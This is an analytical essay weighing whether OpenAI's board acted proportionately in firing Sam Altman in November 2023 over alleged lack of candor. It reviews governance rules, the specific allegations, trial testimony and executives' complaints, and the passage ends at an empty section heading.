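# Whether Sam Altman's alleged lack of candor justified firing him from OpenAI in 2023 rather than a lesser measure

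## What did the board decide, and what would make the decision proportionate?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, its board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and co-founder, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. By the following Tuesday night, he had agreed to return under a mostly new board. His return left open whether the directors had been right to remove him, and whether a milder step would have dealt with the problem they believed they had.

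Whether a milder step than firing Altman would have been enough is a question of proportionality, meaning how well a measure fits the conduct that prompted it. Judging that fit requires some understanding of the board's role, because it did not answer to shareholders.

### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. This research turned out to need billions of dollars' worth of computing power, so in 2019 the lab set up a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced that it had capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their stake, reserved anything above the cap for the nonprofit, and left the nonprofit's board in control. Investors and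 employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its Charter, a short statement of principles, came before their own financial interest.

The arrangement still held in 2023. Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned the company that governed the for-profit business, in which Microsoft held a minority stake. They quote OpenAI's description of the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary" as humanity, not investors. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investor agreement signed that April, carried a notice on its first page that duty to the mission took precedence over profit and that the company might never make a profit.

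In an ordinary start-up, the investors hold board seats and can help replace a chief executive or a board they dislike. At OpenAI, the bylaws in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's registry of charities, gave sitting directors the exclusive right to elect and remove one another. Fried and Reiter (2026) criticize this design as having a built-in conflict, because the firm takes money from people who want profit, then lets "self-appointed individuals" decide how much of that profit to give up. They may be right, but under that design a director who put investors' returns ahead of the mission would have been failing at the job.

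The board had six members in November 2023 (the "prior board"). Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were independent directors, with no job at the company and no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Earlier that autumn, Sutskever had sent a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct to the independent directors and nobody else on the board, as he confirmed under oath in the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever and the three independent directors formed the majority that voted to remove Altman.

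Altman lost his post and his seat on the board. OpenAI announced that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" but would remain president. This understated the change, because his fellow directors had removed him from the board altogether, as Fortune (2023) reported. Brockman resigned from the company within hours.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive on the Friday. By Saturday there were reports that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted Altman back, but on Sunday it replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman their own research lab, and by that evening, according to Tech Brew (2023), 95 percent of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board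 made up of the technology executive Bret Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Metz (2023) reported Altman's formal reinstatement on 29 November, along with a non-voting observer seat on the board for Microsoft.

### The statement of 17 November

The board gave its reasons in two sentences of a blog post announcing a "leadership transition" (OpenAI, 2023). It said it had concluded, after a "deliberative review process", that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had made it harder for the directors to carry out their duties, and that they had therefore lost confidence in his ability to lead. The rest of the post introduces Murati, thanks Altman for his contributions and restates the mission. The post gives no example of anything he had said or failed to say.

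That reasoning contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first concerns candor, which requires a chief executive not only to avoid lying but also to tell the board, truthfully and without being asked, what it needs to know to do its job. He can fall short by making a false statement, telling a misleading half-truth, or keeping quiet. The word "consistently" also points to a pattern. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* cites a person familiar with the directors' reasoning, who said that no single incident led to the dismissal, only a growing sense among the majority that they could not trust Altman to be fully candid. A pattern is harder to demonstrate to outsiders than a single lie, because each incident may look trivial and much depends on who remembers telling what to whom. For the directors, a pattern may be worse than a single lie, because they cannot tell which of his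 later reports to believe.

The other claim is that this lack of candor got in the way of the board's work. A chief executive can be dishonest about trivial things without obstructing the board, but outside directors rely largely on executives for information about the company. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a director was "fully protected" when relying in good faith on reports from the company's officers, a rule that makes sense only if the officers report honestly. According to the source who spoke to Axios, the directors saw the safe development of increasingly capable technology as their main job, and felt they could not do it if they could not trust what Altman was telling them.

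There was apparently no hidden scandal behind the firing, though observers at the time assumed there was. An internal memo that leaked the next day ruled out "malfeasance" and described a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. That made the wording of the announcement even stranger. Departing executives usually get faint praise or a line about spending more time with the family, but the board publicly challenged Altman's honesty without giving readers any facts to judge the charge by. Directors can dismiss a chief executive without accusing him of anything, so any judgement of whether the board did too much should consider the wording as well as the firing.

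### Four questions, often run together

Judging the firing requires answering at least four questions. Did the board have the power to dismiss Altman? Was his conduct a sufficient ground? Was dismissal necessary, given what else the directors could have done? Did they carry it out fairly? Both defenders and critics of the firing tend to answer one of these questions as though it settled several.

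The board's power to fire Altman is easy to establish. Under bylaws dating from January 2016, officers served "at the pleasure of the Board". A majority of the directors at a valid meeting could remove any officer with cause (for specified misconduct) or without it (with no stated fault), subject to any rights under an employment contract. OpenAI may have amended the bylaws before 2023, but the voting rule seems to have stayed the same. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Columbia law professor David Schizer, says a simple majority was required at the time. Schizer was an expert witness for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who later sued Altman and the company. According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the court that a nonprofit has no owners, that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among its board's most important responsibilities, and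 that it is appropriate to discharge one who is not advancing the mission.

In a podcast interview that came up at the trial, and that California Insider quotes, Altman granted that the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but added that "in practice it didn't quite work". He was right on both points. Investors had almost no formal say at OpenAI, but they supplied the capital, and Microsoft also supplied the computing resources that ran the technology. The board's inability to enforce its decision is relevant to whether firing Altman was wise, but not to whether it had the power to fire him.

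In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission as well as returns. Removing the chief executive now takes two-thirds of the business's non-employee directors. In 2023 four votes out of six were enough, and the decision to fire Altman has to be judged by the rules in force then.

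Whether Altman's conduct was sufficient grounds for firing him is a separate question from whether the board had the authority to do it. The question is partly factual, about what he did and how well the directors had established it, and partly evaluative, about whether a chief executive should lose his job for that sort of conduct. Some conduct requires removal. A board that kept on an embezzler, for example, would be failing in its duty. Much more conduct permits removal without requiring it, and reasonable directors may differ about what to do in those cases. Showing that the board was not required to fire Altman is therefore not enough to show that firing him was wrong.

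Whether firing Altman was necessary depends on the alternatives. The directors could have reprimanded him, tightened their oversight, suspended him during an investigation, or negotiated an exit, with both sides agreeing on the timing, terms and public wording. Even if every allegation was true and serious, one of these lesser measures might still have been enough.

A lawful procedure can still be unfair, as the bylaws show. They required at least forty-eight hours' notice to every director before a special board meeting, and Brockman, the chair, said afterwards that he had not known the meeting was going to happen. That looks like a breach. But the directors were also legally the corporation's "members", and a majority of members could remove a director in writing, without a meeting or notice. Under the 2016 text, the other four directors could therefore have removed Altman and Brockman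 from the board first, then dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent. Whether or not they acted in that order, they had a lawful way to do it without giving either man any warning or chance to reply, and few people would call that fair merely because it was lawful.

WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired to review the firing, found that the prior board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. It also found that the prior board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond. Each side can cite the finding that favors it as if it were the overall conclusion. The summary has no finding on whether a lesser measure would have worked.

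No court has ruled on the dismissal either. Several of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, but in May 2026 the jury decided that he had brought his claims too late, after deliberating for less than two hours, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). His claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so even a verdict on the merits might not have addressed the dismissal.

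### A three-part test

A dismissal is proportionate if it meets three conditions. The conduct must be serious enough, and well enough established, to warrant losing the job (seriousness). Any milder measure must have been inadequate (necessity). The dismissal must not do too much harm for what it achieves (balance of harm and benefit). OpenAI's bylaws imposed no such test, so a board that failed it would have acted badly but not necessarily unlawfully.

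In an invented case, the manager of an animal shelter hides from her trustees for eight months that the city has cut the shelter's grant. Relying on her figures, they sign a lease on a second building. Her deception is serious, but she is otherwise good at running the shelter, and the city and the bank will send their letters to the treasurer if the trustees ask. The trustees could reprimand her, take the accounts away from her and get the facts from those letters. Firing her would therefore pass the test of seriousness but fail the test of necessity. If she were the only person who dealt with the city and the bank, and had already broken a promise to keep the trustees informed, milder measures would look hopeless and dismissal would pass the test of necessity too. It could still fail because of the harm it would do, if the shelter's licence were in her name and the shelter had to close the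 day she left.

Whether firing Altman was necessary depends on what a lesser measure had to achieve. If the complaint was that the directors could not do their work, a lesser measure would have been enough if it gave them reliable information again, whether or not it punished anybody. Requiring Altman to report more would have been of limited use if the board did not believe him, unless the directors could check his reports with someone else.

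The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission, so the harm caused by the firing should also be judged by its effect on that mission. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that Microsoft's shares fell 1.7 percent on the day, taking nearly $47 billion off its market value. The directors of a conventional company would worry a great deal about hurting their largest backer. OpenAI's directors had reason to worry only so far as this damaged the nonprofit's ability to pursue its purpose, for example by putting computing power at risk or driving researchers away. The harm could be large even by that measure, because the board could not steer the development of AGI if the staff left.

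It is fairer to judge whether the firing was proportionate by what the directors knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, by 17 November than by the fact that it was reversed within a week. According to Axios's source, they expected an outside campaign against the decision but did not foresee that nearly all employees would object. If a few discreet conversations would have warned them, the miscalculation counts against them when weighing the firing's harms against its benefits, but it doesn't affect whether Altman had been candid.

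## What did Altman allegedly withhold from the board or misstate to it?

The board's announcement gave no examples. Examples came out piecemeal over the next two and a half years, at first from anonymous sources in newspapers and later from directors speaking under their own names. Toner gave her first long account in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She accused Altman of "withholding information", misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

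She and McCauley went over much of this again under oath, in depositions for Musk's lawsuit that jurors watched on video in May 2026. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes a passage in which a lawyer asked McCauley whether each of six incidents had contributed to the firing. She agreed that all six had, mostly with a plain yes. Her answers are good evidence of why the directors fired Altman but weaker evidence of what he had said or done, because the lawyer described the incidents and McCauley only agreed. Both women also lost their board seats over the affair and have a reason to defend the decision, just as Altman has a reason to discredit it.

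### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 without telling the board beforehand, which nobody seems to dispute. Toner said on the podcast that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", and *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her sworn testimony that she saw screenshots there. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which carries Business Insider's report of the same deposition, says she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts can be true, and management didn't tell her in either.

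*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical review of her claims one by one, quotes Altman's reply from an interview soon after the podcast. He said that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a broader release plan. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) covered a similar reply by Taylor and Summers, of the new board, in *The Economist* on 30 May 2024. They described ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful the company's models were in conversation and pointed out that the underlying model was already on the market, but they did not claim that anyone had told the old board about the release.

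This defense has a lot of merit. The review quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many staff, including some who worked on safety, did not notice its release. The directors had already seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a much stronger model, in the summer of 2022. From what people knew that November, ChatGPT was a chat window on an old model. The review concludes that Altman's silence would be clear misconduct only if he had broken a rule or expectation the board had set about releases.

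Still, a board whose main job was to see that powerful AI reached the public safely might expect to hear that the company was about to release a free chatbot to the public, and a one-line email would have been enough. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Her testimony carries somewhat less weight because she is the mother of several of Musk's children, his lawyers represented her, and Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers in court often differed slightly from those in her deposition. But if she is right, Altman knew soon after the launch that the directors wanted to hear about such things, which makes later omissions harder to excuse.

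Altman's failure to tell the board about ChatGPT was therefore an omission, and taken alone a fairly minor one. Toner testified that it did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", but that it led her to believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". One missing email about a product that hardly anyone expected to matter is weak evidence for that conclusion.

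### Who owned the Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund is a venture capital fund for young AI companies. It began at the end of 2021 with $175 million from Microsoft and others, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. Altman legally owned the fund, despite its name.

Toner testified that the board found this out more or less by accident. At a dinner, some founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned who owned the fund. They had already been worried about fairness to investors, since OpenAI was lending its engineers' time to companies whose profits might go elsewhere. Now they also worried about Altman's own position, because he sat on the board as a "supposedly independent board director",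 in Toner's words. "Independent" here meant having no financial interest in OpenAI, so it could include a chief executive who held no shares.

Altman told the jury that he had never received any money from the fund. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he said he had been its general partner, the role that controls a fund, only temporarily. His reason was that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving the role to any of the others would have had bad tax consequences. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because it wanted to start quickly and this was the easiest way, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. Two months later, news came that he had handed control to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021.

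These explanations fit together well enough. The sceptical review adds that OpenAI gave its version during an investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, when a false statement would have been risky. But the complaint is that Altman didn't tell the directors he owned the fund, and the explanations cover only why he owned it. The directors could not judge whether he was independent if he decided for himself which interests were too nominal to mention. He seems to have disclosed another interest properly. Zilis disliked a proposed deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested, but both men had told the board about their stakes.

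Whether Altman only failed to disclose the fund or did something worse depends on what he told his fellow directors in private. Toner said on the podcast that Altman "constantly" claimed to have no financial interest in the company. If he told the board that without mentioning the fund, he gave it a misleading half-truth. The review looked for public examples and found only narrower statements, such as his literally true remark to a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Unless a record of the private assurances turns up, omission is the safer description. The six incidents that the lawyer put to McCauley also don't include the fund, although she did raise undisclosed conflicts of interest in court, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

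### GPT-4 and the safety panel

Two of the allegations concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a panel that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes the most detailed account, which comes from a book by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. In winter 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

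If Hagey has this right, it is the clearest false statement on the list, because whether the panel approved a feature does not depend on anyone's memory of a tone of voice. McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's assurance was a factor in the firing. On the podcast, Toner had said only that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", and the sceptical review fairly replied that this could be a big deal but came with no details. Hagey and McCauley have since supplied some, but neither shows what Altman believed when he spoke. An executive in a hurry could easily think that three approvals had gone through when two were still pending. If Altman made that mistake, he misinformed the board without lying to it.

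The other allegation is that Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, before OpenAI launched the model publicly in March 2023. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi identifies the test version as Sydney, the early chatbot for Microsoft's Bing search engine. He thinks Sydney may have had lasting effects, because accounts of its behavior ended up in later models' training data.

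The breach seems to have been Microsoft's, although thezvi writes that Altman "allowed" it. Altman is accused of not disclosing it, which counts against him only from when he knew. McCauley's one-word confirmation does not establish when he found out. The published accounts include no specific answer from Altman on India or the three enhancements, only his general denials in court.

Both episodes bear more directly on the board's duties than ChatGPT does. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. Directors in that position, most of them not engineers, can't judge a model themselves, but they can check that a competent panel has reviewed it. Wrongly telling them that the panel had approved three features, then not mentioning a test that had skipped the panel, would have left them believing that the safeguard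 was working when it had partly failed. That would be true even if all three features and the Indian test were harmless.

### The attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023, Toner co-published a paper that described the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival AI company, more favorably than OpenAI's. Altman told her that she had harmed the company and began sounding out other directors about removing her. The charge is that he told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should go, when McCauley had said no such thing. A chief executive can object to a director's published criticism of the company, and tell her colleagues so, without being dishonest.

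Such a remark would matter because removing a director took four of the six votes. If Altman could count on Brockman's vote and win Sutskever's, McCauley's would have been the fourth. Sutskever would have believed that his own vote would decide the outcome.

The sceptical review points out that news reports differed over what Altman did. *The New York Times* wrote that he had told directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false". *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that in one conversation he had "left a misleading perception" to that effect. Telling Sutskever outright that McCauley wanted Toner gone would be a false statement, whereas letting him infer it from something vaguer would be a misleading half-truth. The lawyer asked McCauley about the stronger version, that Altman had quoted her as saying Toner should "obviously" leave, and she agreed that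 this was a misrepresentation. McCauley knows better than anyone what she had said about Toner, but she apparently knows only at second hand what Altman said to Sutskever about it.

Altman replied in 2024 that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. The review found the public evidence equivocal and leaned slightly in his favor, partly because the new directors had presumably read WilmerHale's findings and still kept him on. McCauley's sworn answer has since strengthened the case against him. thezvi considered this episode enough to justify the firing, because a chief executive who lies to directors about one another to gain control of the board should lose his job, whatever else he has done. That principle seems right. Unlike the other episodes, which concerned what the directors knew about the company, this one concerned who would supervise him. The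 principle applies only if Altman knew that what he was saying was untrue.

According to Toner, Altman had tried something similar six months earlier, in April 2023, when he emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo should probably step down. D'Angelo's company had a product, Poe, that ran on other firms' language models. The directors had recently agreed that a conflict was excessive only if a director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and D'Angelo's company was not. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about that first. She said she later found out that Altman had either never had the conversation or had complained only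 that Poe used Anthropic's models.

Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to get rid of a director who had started to take his job more seriously. She may be right, but she is the only source for this account, and part of it is second-hand. She was also unsure which version of the conversation had taken place.

Some of the directors' other complaints had little to do with candor. Toner testified that Altman delayed adding an AI safety expert to the board and kept proposing people with commercial start-up backgrounds, which helped cause a deadlock. He also told his colleagues that he wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the election campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. It was a bad idea, but he raised it openly and dropped it when the three independent directors said it was very inappropriate, which is roughly how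 a candid chief executive would behave. Such complaints might support dismissing someone for resisting oversight, but not announcing that he had not been candid.

### Altman's answer in court

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed "misunderstandings", according to Wang (2026) in *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead described miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026) noted that he admitted to having lied occasionally in his life, though most people have.

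Altman denies intending to deceive, but a chief executive can fail to be candid without that intent. If the jurors believed him fully, the two alleged false statements, about the GPT-4 features and about McCauley, would count as mistakes. The omissions would still be failures of candor, because the directors were not told about the fund or the test, whatever the reason. Intent matters a great deal for the remedy, however, because a board can expect some improvement if it asks a careless executive to be more careful, while the same request would only show a liar what to hide better.

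Altman also doubted that lack of candor was the board's full reason for firing him, and remarked that "they asked me to come back the next morning". But investors and staff were pressing the directors hard by then, so the invitation may show only that the directors feared losing the company. His objection to the board's explanation was stronger. He testified that when the directors fired him, they said he had not been consistently candid but refused to explain why, so he had no specific charge to answer.

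Taylor and Summers defended Altman differently in 2024, writing that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming" on all relevant issues. But he had just regained his job after being fired over a charge of withholding information, which gave him a strong reason to be forthcoming with his new directors. Their experience is better evidence that he could work candidly with a board than that he had done so with the previous one.

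### Do small failings add up to a large one?

The five main episodes look quite different from one another when set side by side.

| Episode | Who attests to it | Reply | Kind of failing, if true | Importance to the board's duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch, November 2022 | Toner, McCauley and Zilis, under oath | Low-key release of an existing model | Omission | Low by itself |
| Startup Fund, from 2021 | Toner, under oath | Temporary, for tax reasons; no money received | Omission, or half-truth if he also denied any interest | Moderate |
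| GPT-4 approvals, winter 2022 | Hagey's book; McCauley, under oath | General denial only | False statement | High |
| India test, before March 2023 | Hagey's book; McCauley, under oath | General denial only | Omission | High, if he knew |
| McCauley's view of Toner, October 2023 | McCauley, under oath; Toner, in an interview | Disputes Toner's recollection | False statement, or half-truth | High |

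Toner testified that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" and that the firing had no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). On the podcast she said that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, and that after years of this the four who fired him could no longer believe what he told them. The natural objection is that five weak complaints don't add up to a strong case, and that a board can always compile complaints against a chief executive it wants to remove.

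The directors' argument is sound as a point about evidence, up to a limit, and some invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose an incident of this kind is twice as likely under an unreliable chief executive as under an honest one who is in a hurry. One incident is then weak evidence, but five independent incidents favor unreliability by 32 to 1, because the odds multiply. A director who at first thought Altman was nine times likelier to be reliable than unreliable would end up almost 80 percent sure that he was unreliable, even though every incident had a plausible excuse.

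These incidents are not fully independent evidence, because the same few people noticed and interpreted most of them. Once those people had stopped trusting Altman, they were likely to take his next ambiguous remark badly. Toner said the directors were already talking seriously about firing him when the episode over her paper occurred. The incidents also have to be weighed against the number of things he got right. A chief executive who tells his board 500 things a year and gets 1% of them wrong by honest mistake will make five false statements, and a list of only those five would make him look dishonest.

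A better argument for the directors is that the errors all favored Altman. Each left the directors with less reason to interfere, or would have helped remove a director who did. If they were honest mistakes, some should have brought him more scrutiny than he deserved. Selective memory could also explain the pattern, since people seldom record the times a colleague's mistake worked in their favor, but the direction of the errors is still stronger evidence than their number.

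Whether small failings add up to a serious one is a separate question from whether they add up to proof. Five minor omissions may do little direct harm, but they can also leave directors unsure which of the CEO's other statements to trust, so their seriousness can't be judged by adding up the harm from each. McCauley told the court that the directors no longer had enough confidence in what they were hearing to make informed decisions. Candor means that they should not have had to go looking for information, but they did have some ability to check what they were told. Toner found out about the GPT-4 approvals, and D'Angelo found out about the fund by sending an email.

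Repeated lapses are also more serious once someone has complained. If the whole board objected to the silence over ChatGPT, as Zilis says, Altman could hardly claim almost a year later that he didn't know how seriously the directors took such things. This argument doesn't apply to every allegation. He may have given the assurance about the GPT-4 features before anyone had complained, since both events happened in the same winter, and the Startup Fund had been in his name since 2021.

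The allegations also differ greatly in importance. The case for calling Altman dishonest, rather than careless about keeping his board informed, depends largely on two alleged false statements, one about the GPT-4 approvals and one about McCauley, and on whether he knew they were false. Without those, the case against him would consist mainly of things he failed to mention, some of which he may have thought unimportant. The ChatGPT allegation adds little to the case. Toner hurt her side by opening her 2024 account with it, because it was the easiest to answer, and Taylor and Summers answered it.

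## What did senior executives say about how he managed them?

The independent directors were also hearing complaints from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, believed Altman misled his executives and set them against one another. Toner testified that their complaints had significantly advanced the board's own concerns, as Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

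The announcement of 17 November referred only to Altman's communications with the board, not to these complaints. A chief executive can treat his staff badly while telling his directors everything they need to know. The executives' complaints therefore help to justify the firing only if the conduct was bad enough to warrant dismissal by itself, or if it affected what the directors could find out.

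### The Sutskever memo

On the first page of his 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said that the independent directors had asked for the memo after he told them his views, and that he had thought the appropriate action was "termination". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports his later court testimony that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. He therefore had a strong financial reason not to harm the company by exaggerating. But the memo was written to make a case against Altman and relied largely on screenshots from Murati, so it is unlikely to give his side.

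One part of it concerned Jakub Pachocki, the senior researcher who would replace Sutskever as chief scientist in 2024. Sutskever wrote that the episode involved Altman lying, undermining both him and Murati, and pitting Pachocki against him. When a lawyer asked what the lie was, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Altman may have been lying, or he may have been undecided or changed his mind between the two conversations. To establish that he lied, we would need to know what he told each man and whether he already knew that both things could not be true.

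Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", Sutskever cited a dispute from several years earlier over Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who left in 2020 to co-found Anthropic. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever complained that Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. He testified that he did not know the exact conditions but had an overall sense that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

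That is a complaint about indecision. By Sutskever's own account, Altman deceived nobody here. Sutskever was also on the other side of the dispute, so he was partly faulting Altman for not backing him. Leaving such a demand unanswered still does harm and can set colleagues against each other, even if the manager doesn't mean to. Brockman had to wonder whether he would keep his job, and everyone involved had a reason to lobby Altman. But Amodei had left about three years before the memo, and his old ultimatum was poor evidence of a problem that the board needed to solve in 2023.

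Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm that Altman ran before OpenAI, had pushed him out for "similar behaviors", such as creating chaos and pitting people against each other. If so, Altman had continued this behavior in a new job, and a reprimand would probably not have stopped it. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has said publicly that he and his colleagues did not want Altman to leave and only wanted him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

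Potentially the gravest accusation came in a section of the memo headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", which discussed meetings between Murati and Altman that a colleague, Diane Yoon, had attended. A chief executive who punishes a deputy for criticizing him teaches everyone else to keep quiet, which is much worse than leaving two researchers unsure of their roles. But subtle retaliation looks a lot like the ordinary awkwardness that follows a difficult conversation. Yoon might have been able to tell the difference, but Sutskever had not spoken to her.

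### What the lawyers thought about GPT-4 Turbo

The best-supported episode in the memo concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. Sutskever described the episode under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, the company's general counsel, and the DSB was its Deployment Safety Board.

Jurors heard Murati's own account on 6 May 2026, in a recorded deposition. According to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), she said Altman had told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the panel. She checked with Kwon, who wrote back that he was "confused where sam got that impression". She testified that what the two men were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the panel reviewed the model anyway. A lawyer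 asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "No".

This is firmer evidence than the rest of the memo, because Murati took part in both conversations. But she could not know at first hand what Kwon had said to Altman. Altman may have asked a vague question, got a vague answer and taken it as the one he wanted, especially if he assumed that a new version of an existing model needed no fresh review. Kwon's message is equally consistent with that explanation and with Altman having made up a legal opinion to save time.

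An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal". Its consequences were minor because the model went to the panel, and it went there because Murati did not take Altman's word for what the lawyers had decided.

The episode also resembles two of the directors' allegations, about the GPT-4 approvals and about McCauley's view of Toner. With both GPT-4 Turbo and McCauley, Altman allegedly attributed a convenient opinion to someone absent, who did not support his account when asked.

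Amodei also kept notes on Altman, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions alongside Sutskever's memos. He described an older incident of the same type. Altman told him and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, that a senior executive had said they were plotting a coup. Daniela fetched the executive, who denied saying it. Altman remembers accusing them only of "political behavior". Nothing suggests that the directors had Amodei's notes in 2023, so the incident cannot count among their reasons. It is some evidence that they had judged Altman correctly, though Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals.

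The GPT-4 Turbo story also helps the directors' case because, unlike most of the other allegations, it did not start with a director. Murati discovered the discrepancy by asking a company lawyer a routine question.

### What Murati was complaining about

Murati told the court she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she also said he was deceptive at times, had pitted executives against one another and had undermined her in her job. In testimony carried by Slashdot, she said he had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things" and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

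Murati said under oath that her issue with Altman was not about safety but about "Sam creating chaos", and that her criticism was "completely management related". This seems slightly at odds with her main example, which concerned a safety review. It also sounds milder than the account in Fortune (2025), which reported that she and Sutskever had both questioned whether Altman was suitable for his role. The accounts can be reconciled, since an executive can object to false information about a safety review because it makes her job impossible, without thinking that the model is dangerous. But citing Murati as a witness that Altman put the public at risk goes beyond her sworn testimony.

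A document from before ChatGPT's launch supports her description. On 30 September 2022, Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently gave it to him. Field quotes her as writing that "constant panic" over projects and people was generating "chaos and churn", and that pressure from above kept changing the company's priorities. OpenAI's top goal was $100 million in revenue, and she wrote that Altman held that it did not matter how they got there. He would tell her that some team was too slow or failing, while also saying that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to bring such worries directly to her, because "I don't want to find out from others".

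None of the complaints Field quotes accuses Altman of lying, but Murati says he told her something untrue about GPT-4 Turbo the following year. Either his conduct had got worse, or she had come to see the same conduct differently. She still wanted him to remain chief executive.

### Conflict avoidance and ambition

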